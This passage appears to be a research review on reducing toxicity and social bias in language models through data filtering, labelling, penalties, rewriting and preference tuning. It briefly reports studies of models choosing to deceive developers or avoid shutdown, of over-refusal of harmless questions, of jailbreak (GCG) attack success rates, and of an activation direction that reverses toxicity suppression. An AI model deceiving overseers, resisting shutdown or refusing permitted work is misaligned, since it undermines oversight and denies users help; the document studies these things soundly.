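| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
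|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

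Without any treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the model trained without 4chan data. After each treatment it was the less toxic of the two, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. DPO made the largest difference among the training methods. It hardly improved the model without 4chan data, but it cut the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by almost half and its RealToxicityPrompts score by more than two-thirds.

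Adding 4chan data reduced toxicity after DPO only up to a point. ToxiGen scores fell from 38.9 with no 4chan data to 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10% and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. On RealToxicityPrompts, the lowest score came at 10%. Even at 20%, the tuned model scored well below the one trained without 4chan data. Li and colleagues chose the 25% mixture only to be sure they went past the best proportion, and they do not recommend it.

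### What steering costs

The strong steering that produced the lowest toxicity scores also raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so it typically gave each token only 54% of the probability it had given before. The model without 4chan kept 76%. This fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, which predicts less damage in the 4chan model because its concept of toxicity is clearer. However, the same setting may have moved the two models by different amounts, so comparing them at a similar loss is fairer.

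On ToxiGen, the 4chan model did much better in that comparison. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage almost disappeared at the stronger settings, where the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the other model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

Li and colleagues also ran the GCG attack with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the model trained without 4chan data and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan data. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. That final gap is only 15 requests, which could be chance, and some attacks on the 4chan model may have failed because steering had damaged its writing more. The researchers did not attack the models they had tuned with DPO, so it remains unknown whether exposure to 4chan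 makes preference tuning harder to break.

### Why the odds do not simply multiply

If average ToxiGen scores are treated as rates, Li's results can roughly test the odds formula's assumption that the effect of tuning is independent of the base rate. DPO lowered the odds of toxic text from 0.71 to 0.64 in the model trained without 4chan data, a factor of 1.1, and from 0.98 to 0.38 in the model trained with 10% 4chan data, a factor of 2.6. If DPO had lowered the second model's odds by only a factor of 1.1, that model's score would have been about 47 instead of 27.5.

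Supervised fine-tuning had already brought the two models close together. DPO then reduced the odds by a factor of 1.02 for one model and 1.6 for the other. By either measure, the pretraining data changed how much the model learned from the same comparisons.

One possible reason is that a general-purpose collection of comparisons probably contains few pairs in which one answer insults somebody, so a model has to extend a general preference for better answers to cases it has not seen. A model with a clear concept of toxicity could do this more easily. If that is right, the advantage should shrink when the comparisons deal with abuse directly, as adversarial data do, because the model can learn from them what to avoid. Li and colleagues did not try such data.

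### How far the result applies to filtering

Li and colleagues added toxic text to C4 but never filtered it. A toxicity filter would reduce the abuse in C4 below any level they tested, so they overstate their result when they call it a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data.

The added text also differs from what a filter removes. It came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where much of the abuse targets ethnic and religious groups, and ToxiGen's prompts also deal with hostility to groups. A web filter removes a mixture that includes pornography, news reports and arguments against racism. Losing that mixture could do either more or less harm to later tuning than losing 4chan posts would.

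Corpus size also matters. Each corpus had about 20 billion tokens from C4, roughly an eighth of the full C4 dataset. Developers of current models use far more text, which may still contain millions of harmful documents after filtering. A large model might form a clear concept of toxicity from those alone, if learning the concept depends on the number of examples rather than their share of the corpus. The toy experiment didn't test this because it varied only the share.

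The toxicity scores all came from Perspective, and no human raters checked them. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the finished models again to see whether the toxic output returned. The 4chan model was more toxic before DPO, so it would return to a higher level of toxicity if later training undid DPO's effects.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) says its results on text about how AI systems behave agree with Li's, but it expects filtering to remain important in some deployments.

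Coalson and colleagues come closer to testing a real filter. They trained models for four passes over a billion tokens of web text. For the filtered version, they replaced documents that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25 with clean text, keeping the amount of training data the same. The table gives expected maximum toxicity over 25 continuations for Pythia-1B, as scored by Detoxify and by a second classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity.

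| Method | Detoxify | Implicit-toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Filtered corpus | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| Penalty on toxic tokens in pretraining | 0.118 | 0.245 |
| The same penalty, then DPO | 0.097 | – |

The filter also used Detoxify to select text for removal, so Detoxify's scores favour filtering. Filtering and DPO did equally well on the second classifier. By Detoxify's scores, filtering helped more on toxic prompts and DPO helped more on harmless ones.

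The researchers did not apply DPO to the filtered model, which would have settled most of this question. Still, their results imply that the combination would have done at least about as well as DPO alone, unless DPO made the filtered model more toxic. In Li's experiment, by contrast, the 4chan model with DPO scored far better than the clean model without DPO.

The penalty used in pretraining gives indirect evidence on how well DPO works on a model that is already less toxic. Before DPO, the ordinary Pythia-1B produced at least one toxic continuation for 59.1% of prompts, and the penalised version did so for 6.5%. DPO reduced these figures to 43.3% and 4.8%, which divides the odds of a toxic continuation by 1.9 for the ordinary model and 1.4 for the penalised one. DPO was less effective on the penalised version of all four models that Coalson and colleagues tested this way. The penalised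 Llama-3.2-1B was slightly more toxic after DPO (9.2%) than before (8.5%).

DPO therefore reduced toxicity less when the starting model was cleaner, as in Li's experiment, but this time the cleaner model ended up far less toxic. The penalised models were trained on the toxic tokens and learned to give them low probability, so they may have been better able to detect abuse than a model trained on a filtered corpus would be. They were also worse at predicting ordinary text: Pythia-1B had a perplexity of 22.2 with the penalty and 18.7 without it.

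### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford reached a more favourable result for filtering, at least when it was precise. Their method removes medical tokens and keeps the rest of the document:

1. Label the tokens in a sample of 128,000 documents as medical or not, using features from another model's activations that respond to medical subjects.
2. Train a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token, so it can tell a virus in a hospital from a virus in a computer.
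3. Run the classifier over the whole corpus.
4. Replace each medical token with a placeholder, or leave it in place but do not train the model to predict it. The researchers call these options removal and loss masking.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. Token filtering could also reduce medical ability much more. Its effect was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in compute, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

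Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. This suggests that filtering only the pretraining text mixed in during RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues propose, would take less work but might not be very effective. However, Ngo and colleagues did reduce toxicity by continuing to train an existing model on filtered text.

Rathi and Radford then tested whether the filtered models could still learn to refuse. They fine-tuned chat versions with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering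 did worst, because it refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

Document filtering failed partly because of the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model did somewhat better, but still slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Token removal still did clearly best.

These results seem to contradict Li's, but Rathi and Radford argue that refusing medical questions is an easier task. A model that has read almost nothing about medicine only has to notice that a question contains unfamiliar material. Most insults consist of ordinary words, so a model trained on a filtered corpus can't recognize them this way. It will have read every word of "people like you don't belong here" many times, and has to judge what the words mean together.

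Their own tests support this explanation. Classifiers built on the filtered models' activations could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as those built on unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. But token filtering made small models much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, a distinction within the subject that had been filtered out.

Preference tuning against toxicity requires a model to distinguish between using a slur as an insult, quoting it in a complaint and asking what it means. A filter that removed every page containing the slur might leave the word so unfamiliar that the model learns to refuse whenever it appears. That would stop some insults, but the model would also refuse to explain the word to someone who asks.

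## Labelling, penalising or rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Deleting toxic text from the training data makes a model less likely to produce abuse but can also make it worse at recognising abuse. Some researchers have therefore kept the text and changed how the model learns from it, so that it might still recognise abuse without producing it.

Suppose a web page about a football match includes a comment that insults a player's nationality. The table shows what each method does with it.

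| Method | What the model trains on | What changes at generation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing from the page, or the page without the comment | Nothing |
| Labelling | The whole page, with a marker for toxic text before the comment | The developer puts the marker for harmless text before the prompt |
| Penalising | The whole page, but training makes the toxic words less likely | Nothing |
| Rewriting | The page with a politer version of the comment | Nothing |

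### Labelling

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using text from the Pile for most of their experiments. They scored every sentence with the Detoxify classifier. The method that worked best was conditional training, in which they put a "good" marker before each sentence with a low toxicity score and a "bad" marker before the rest. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker and blocked the model from producing further markers.

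Bayes' rule gives the odds of an insult for a model that has learned the labelled corpus perfectly:

$$\frac{p(\text{insult}\mid\text{good})}{p(\text{polite}\mid\text{good})} = \frac{p(\text{insult})}{p(\text{polite})}\times\frac{p(\text{good}\mid\text{insult})}{p(\text{good}\mid\text{polite})}$$

If the classifier marks 95% of polite sentences and 5% of insults as good, the odds of an insult among sentences marked good are 1/19 of the odds in the whole corpus. Deleting every sentence marked bad would leave a corpus with the same odds, so in theory labelling makes insults no rarer than sentence-level deletion with the same classifier. Any advantage of labelling has to come from what the model learns from the sentences that a filter would have removed.

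In practice, labelling worked slightly better than deletion. The ordinary model's unprompted output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the labelled model. The filtered model had the second-lowest score, although Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents, so the two methods did not treat the same text as toxic. The labelled model also did slightly better than the ordinary one on LAMBADA, while the filtered model did worse. None of the tests measured whether the models could recognise abuse.

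Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the markers late, after ordinary training on 50% or 90% of the data. Neither model became as harmless as the one trained with markers from the start. This is limited evidence against RLHF, because they left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, and they did no preference tuning on the labelled model.

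Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested toxicity labels on models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They split NVIDIA's training corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective API. They added a label such as "This is a toxic post" to most samples that scored at least 0.5, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" to most that scored below 0.1. About 65% of the samples had no label. At generation, they put a non-toxic label before the prompt.

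They compared the instructions with a filter that replaced the samples scoring at least 0.5 for toxicity, about 4% of the corpus, with harmless ones. They measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Averaged over four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the instructions cut this share by 61% and the filter cut it by 17%. For the 8.3-billion-parameter models, the cuts were 70% and 20%.

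Short labels with a toxicity score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", also worked well, reducing toxicity by 54% on average. But all toxic samples had to share one score, and all harmless samples another. In a small model, labels with each sample's exact score reduced toxicity by 7%, compared with 36% for shared scores.

Most of the improvement depended on adding the instruction at generation. Without it, the average gain fell by 54 percentage points, which suggests that the labelled model alone was little better than the ordinary one and worse than the filtered one. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a toxic instruction would make the model produce toxic text. A company can add the harmless instruction to every prompt on its own servers, but it cannot make people who download the model do the same.

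The argument for labelling toxic text instead of deleting it is that models learn to recognise toxicity better, but the results are mixed. Given 32 examples in the prompt, labelled models were on average 1.3% better than ordinary ones at identifying offensive text, while filtered models were 2.5% better. At 8.3 billion parameters, labelling did slightly better than filtering, with a gain of 12.7% against 11.5%. A separate filter that removed 2.5% of documents without replacing them made a 357-million-parameter model 8% worse. Replacing the deleted text may therefore avoid much of the loss, at least when the filter is this mild.

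Labelling takes little more compute than filtering with a classifier, because both require scoring the whole corpus. It also inherits the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier scores African American English as toxic, labelling keeps the dialect in the corpus but teaches the model to avoid it whenever someone asks for harmless text. Prabhumoye and colleagues did no preference tuning either, so neither labelling study shows how well labels work with RLHF or DPO.

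### Penalising

Korbak and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a toxic sentence. The loss for each of these tokens is $-\log(1-p)$ instead of the usual $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token.

Unlikelihood training produced the model that was hardest to prompt into producing toxic text. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT generated prompts meant to elicit toxic text, using earlier successes as examples. The most effective prompt drew continuations with an average toxicity score of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the labelled model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. But the unlikelihood model did very badly on the LAMBADA benchmark. Its training also penalises the ordinary words that make up most of a toxic sentence.

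IF-Guide, the pretraining penalty developed by Coalson and colleagues, is more selective. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if part of its training data counted slightly more. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and collect toxic and harmless continuations of various prompts. For each group, calculate the average gradient of the log-probability, which is the change to the model's weights that would make those continuations more likely.
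2. Score every token in the corpus by how much learning it favours the toxic continuations over the harmless ones.
3. Select tokens with scores in the top 1%, along with their immediate neighbours. Start with documents that contain many high-scoring tokens, and stop at 2% of the corpus.
4. Train a new model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

The score for token $x_j$ is

$$S_j = (\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{harmless}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_j)$$

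where the $\bar g$ terms are the average gradients and $H$, which the researchers approximate, describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. Subtracting the harmless gradient keeps the method from selecting punctuation and common words that help with any continuation. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens, the new model minimises

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_\theta(x_j)+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_\theta(x_j)$$

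with $\lambda=1$.

The table compares IF-Guide with other methods on the smallest model tested and on Llama-3.2-1B. Both the word filter and the classifier filter replaced deleted documents with clean text. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a separate reward model to steer word choice during generation. The toxicity columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and perplexity was measured on harmless text.

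| Method | Pythia-160M, toxic | Pythia-160M, perplexity | Llama-3.2-1B, toxic | Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 25.8 | 59.3% | 17.8 |
| Word filter | 39.0% | 25.6 | 42.2% | 17.8 |
| Classifier filter | 30.4% | 25.6 | 35.0% | 17.7 |
| DPO | 33.0% | 26.5 | 47.8% | 18.0 |
| RAD | 9.4% | – | 13.8% | – |
| IF-Guide | 5.4% | 26.8 | 8.5% | 23.0 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than DPO or either filter, but it made the larger model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the larger models had too little training data. The form of the penalty may also contribute. Unlikelihood training pushes a token's probability down less strongly as that probability falls, whereas IF-Guide keeps pushing and can keep distorting the model after toxic words have become very unlikely.

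Applying the penalty after pretraining avoided most of this damage. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on as many as 800 million further tokens. Expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. For the largest model, about 400 million tokens were enough, which took 0.13% of the compute used in pretraining. Korbak had found that adding labels late worked less well than adding them early, so the best time to intervene may depend on the method.

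The penalised model could still produce abuse. The researchers found a direction in Pythia-1B's final activations that separated toxic from harmless prompts. Moving the activations one way along this direction had no effect, but moving them the other way made the model produce toxic text for every prompt. The penalty seems to have taught the model to suppress toxicity, and someone with access to its weights could reverse that suppression. The study did not test whether ordinary fine-tuning would also reverse it, or whether the model could still recognise abuse in other people's text.

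IF-Guide also takes more computation than deletion, which needs only a classifier score for each document. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. Using Pythia-160M and some shortcuts reduces this to 7.5 hours, and scores from the small model worked about as well. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 7,500 processor hours.

### Rewriting

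Rewriting tries to keep the information in a toxic passage while removing the abuse. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, developed a method that uses two language models:

1. Fine-tune a model with 500 million parameters on hateful text, so that it learns which words are likely there.
2. Ask a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite each text without toxicity and with the same meaning.
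3. As the larger model writes, lower the scores of words that the hateful model favours much more strongly. The more the two models disagree, the stronger the intervention.
4. Generate several versions with different amounts of randomness, and keep the best one.

To choose between versions, the researchers gave each rewrite $y$ of an original text $a$ the score

$$\lambda\,(1-t(y))+(1-\lambda)\,s(a,y)$$

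where $t$ is Detoxify's toxicity score, $s$ is the similarity in meaning according to an embedding model, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.875, beating an exact copy with a toxicity of 0.50, which would score 0.75.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text, rather than pretraining a model on a rewritten corpus. Among ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of hate covered in the rewritten data, the share that drew a toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18% for GPT2-XL and from 59% to 16% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For GPT2-XL, it also fell from 40% to 19% on prompts about disability, which the rewritten data did not cover.

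The models' writing became less varied, with the proportion of distinct word pairs falling by about half, and their MMLU scores fell by one to four percentage points. The researchers did not compare rewriting with deletion, or fine-tune the models on an equal amount of ordinary harmless text. Rewrites made with the prompt alone reduced GPT2-XL's rate only from 54% to 48%, so much of the improvement came from suppressing words the hateful model tended to produce.

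Average similarity between the original and rewritten texts was about 0.87 in a test with three versions per text. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because the researchers used similarity to select the rewrites and did not have people check them. They acknowledge that rewriting may lose sarcasm and emotional intensity.

Preserving meaning can also be the wrong goal, because a polite rewrite of "these people ruin every neighbourhood" may still claim that the group makes neighbourhoods worse. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to test the models, but it was trained mostly on explicit abuse and may score such a sentence as harmless.

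Rewriting takes much more compute than deletion because a model has to generate several versions of every toxic passage. Shao and colleagues did not apply preference tuning afterwards, so it is unclear whether a model trained on rewritten text would be easier or harder to tune.

### Combining rewriting, refusals and labels

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated the harmfulness of web text from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite some of it to add context. One rewrite turns an image-gallery page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.

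The researchers turned the most harmful text, rated 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those conversations into articles about the ethics involved, which they call moral education. They also inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful text. When the model generates a response, a search procedure checks how likely the tag is to follow each possible continuation and discards the riskier half.

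Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a model with standard pretraining and 11% against the safety-pretrained model. Fine-tuning every model on ordinary instructions and safety examples, without RLHF or DPO, brought them all to similarly low rates. Large differences returned after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates after the mathematics fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds an ingredient to the row above.

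| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tags | About 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly easier to attack, which fits the finding that exposure to 4chan helped later tuning. Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the attack success rate by only 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and about 12 for tags. They added the ingredients in a fixed order, so these differences do not show what each would do alone.

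A model trained with the tags only during instruction tuning had an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics training. This suggests that a warning learned throughout pretraining is harder to erase.

These attacks cover requests for many kinds of harmful help, so the results do not measure how often the models would insult anyone. The refusals and moral lessons also gave the models extra practice at the behaviour being tested. A fairer comparison would train the ordinary model on the same examples after pretraining.

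The combined method did not noticeably reduce scores on general benchmarks. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in over-refusal, but they found no such increase when they tested 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. The main drawback was the work of generating the new text, which included more than 100 billion tokens of rewrites, whereas deletion requires only the ratings.

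### Adding examples of good behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a related experiment on how AI systems behave rather than on toxicity. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and asked them to choose between two actions in situations where an AI system could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. Keeping that discussion but adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training data, lowered the rate to 9%. Many of these documents describe a system considering the bad action and rejecting it, so the model learns about both choices.

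The researchers had based the documents on the situations in those questions, which could exaggerate the effect. But on questions with no matching documents, the rates were 40% for ordinary text, 22% after filtering and 6% with the added documents. The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

This experiment did include preference tuning. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. The added documents lowered average scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points, while filtering lowered them by about one point.

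Developers may be able to get most of this benefit without repeating pretraining. After tuning, the rate was 15.2% when the documents were added only in the last 1% of training, and 13.2% when they were present throughout. A similar experiment on toxicity could add examples of people answering abuse decently or explaining why a slur hurts, then compare the resulting model with one trained after toxic text was deleted, giving both the same preference tuning.

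## Why social bias responds less than toxicity

Filters, labels and comparisons of replies work on one or two texts at a time, which is enough to catch an insult but not a pattern such as making every mechanic male. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which describes the chatbot Sparrow, distinguishes instance harms, which a single example can reveal, from distributional harms, which depend on a model's behaviour across many outputs. For example, a chatbot that follows a rule against stereotypes won't write that women make bad scientists, but it may still rarely mention a woman when users ask about notable scientists.

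### Ninety-two nurses in a hundred

Suppose a model continues the sentence "The nurse came off the night shift and" 100 times, and 92 of the continuations call the nurse "she". Each continuation is acceptable on its own. A toxicity filter would have kept the pages that taught the model this pattern, and a red teamer looking for a bad reply would find nothing to submit.

Raters would not catch this bias either. If 92% of continuations say "she", two drawn at random both say it 85% of the time, and only 15% of pairs differ. Even when they differ, the rater has no reason to prefer either, so the reward difference is zero and tuning leaves the odds of "she" at 92 to 8. InstructGPT is consistent with this, since without an instruction its sentence preferences barely differed from GPT-3's.

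A developer could ask raters to favour "he", but the output would be balanced only if their preferences produced a reward gap of exactly $\beta \log 11.5$, or $2.44\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, raters would have to pick "he" 92% of the time. At 0.02, InstructGPT's usual value, they would have to pick it 51.2% of the time, and a 55% preference would in theory put "he" in almost every continuation. Raters comparing two sentences can't work out the right percentage because it depends on $\beta$ and on how lopsided the model already is, and they know neither.

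### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Some biases appear only when a tester changes the input and compares the results. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their version has three steps:

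1. Take a tweet in African American English, with wording such as "they be feelin too real", and a translation into standard American English ("they feel too real").
2. Put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. Compare the probabilities that the model gives to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after each version.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with prompts that never mention race. The prompts used 2,019 translated pairs, along with unrelated tweets in each dialect. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' racial stereotypes. The models' associations with African American English most resembled the 1933 stereotypes and were less favourable than any recorded in the human studies. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 and several other models gave more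 favourable adjectives than people had in any of those studies.

The same method also showed differences in the models' decisions. They were less likely to match speakers of African American English with any job, and the jobs they did associate with the dialect tended to be less prestigious. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Real courts don't convict on such evidence, so the rates mean little, but the gap between them is hard to excuse. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not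 explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with RLHF, to see what human feedback had changed. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (asked about African Americans) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (given text in the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

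The overt stereotypes improved greatly, while the covert ones changed only slightly, and that change was not statistically significant. Feedback training therefore widened the gap between the two, as the researchers conclude. They also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison does not establish that. The two models may also differ in ways other than feedback training.

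Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove overt racism because they know to look for it, whereas common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Filtering might worsen the bias, because a filter could keep an inoffensively worded parody of African American English while deleting pages by people who speak the dialect. C4's blocklist removed text in that dialect at a much higher rate.

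Preference tuning can also add dialect bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American and mainstream English. The models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on the African American English texts, and often scored them lower than the mainstream versions. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect, even in polite text.

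### Associations behind a clean test score

GPT-4 did very well on ordinary bias tests. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, a study in the journal *PNAS*, report this result and then show how much it misses. (The lead author is Xuechunzi Bai of the University of Chicago, not Anthropic's Yuntao Bai.)

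Their main test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with other concepts. The model receives a shuffled list of words, half of them about careers and half about home life, for example, and writes either "Ben" or "Julia" after each. If $N(s,X)$ is the number of words from list $X$ that the model pairs with name $s$, the score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

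where $X_a$ is the list that the stereotype links with $s_a$, and $X_b$ the one it links with $s_b$. A model that gives Julia all seven home words and Ben all seven career words scores 1. If each name gets five words from its stereotyped list and two from the other, the score is 0.43, and an even split scores 0.

The researchers tested eight models, all trained with human feedback, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

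The researchers also had GPT-4 write profiles of two job candidates, one Black and one White, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. It also assigned Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. The bias shrank when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It approved of women studying science almost as readily as women studying humanities, but when it had to divide the subjects between a man and a woman, it tended to give science to the man. A benchmark that tests judgments of one person at a time can easily miss this bias.

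Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested the effect of tuning more directly by comparing the base and tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which share pretraining data. Tuning cut the model's agreement with explicit statements linking "black" to negative things from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in word association tasks, the model made that link 91.4% of the time after tuning, up from 64.1% before. An even-handed model would make it 50% of the time.

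When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's rate fell to 38.5%. They examined the activations of a smaller Llama model and concluded that, after tuning, it treats "black" in these lists as a colour, so nothing triggers its training against racism. That explains the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it also complicates the claim of hidden racism, because a model that links the colour black with tragedy may be repeating an old metaphor, and this may account for some of the high scores on this test. The dialect results and the hiring decisions do not depend on colour words.

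Newer models still make biased associations, although some do so much less when they reason before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test on models available in 2025, using 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study.

| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
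|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two OpenAI models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because the researchers changed only a setting.

Reasoning did not reduce associations with neutral words such as "restore" and "cause", which usually appear near positive and negative words respectively, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, some models detect a stereotype when they reason about the task. If so, reasoning may help less with tasks that look nothing like a bias test.

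Asking a model to check its own answers for bias gives mixed results. GPT-4 largely failed to find the bias in its answers when Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate them, but *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked in a follow-up prompt whether it could be wrong. The gap between explicit and implicit tests also appears for groups that the original study left out. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that seven models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

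### Refusals that depend on the group named

Safety data can create a bias across groups even when each example looks reasonable. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the helpful and harmless dataset that Anthropic published from its RLHF work. They read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were appropriate refusals or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer, for example by writing nonsense or saying it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse.

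In the dataset, "Muslim" and "Jewish" were also more common in the red-team conversations, and "old" and "young" in the ordinary requests for help. A model could learn to treat the names of some groups as a cue to refuse, as it could with other words common in attacks.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by training three older models with DPO, because newer ones would already have had safety training. They trained versions on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on the full dataset without any prompt containing one of 50 identity terms. The table shows how often the resulting models refused XSTest's questions.

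| Model and questions | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, harmless | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large, harmful | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, harmless | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, harmful | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, harmless | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B, harmful | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

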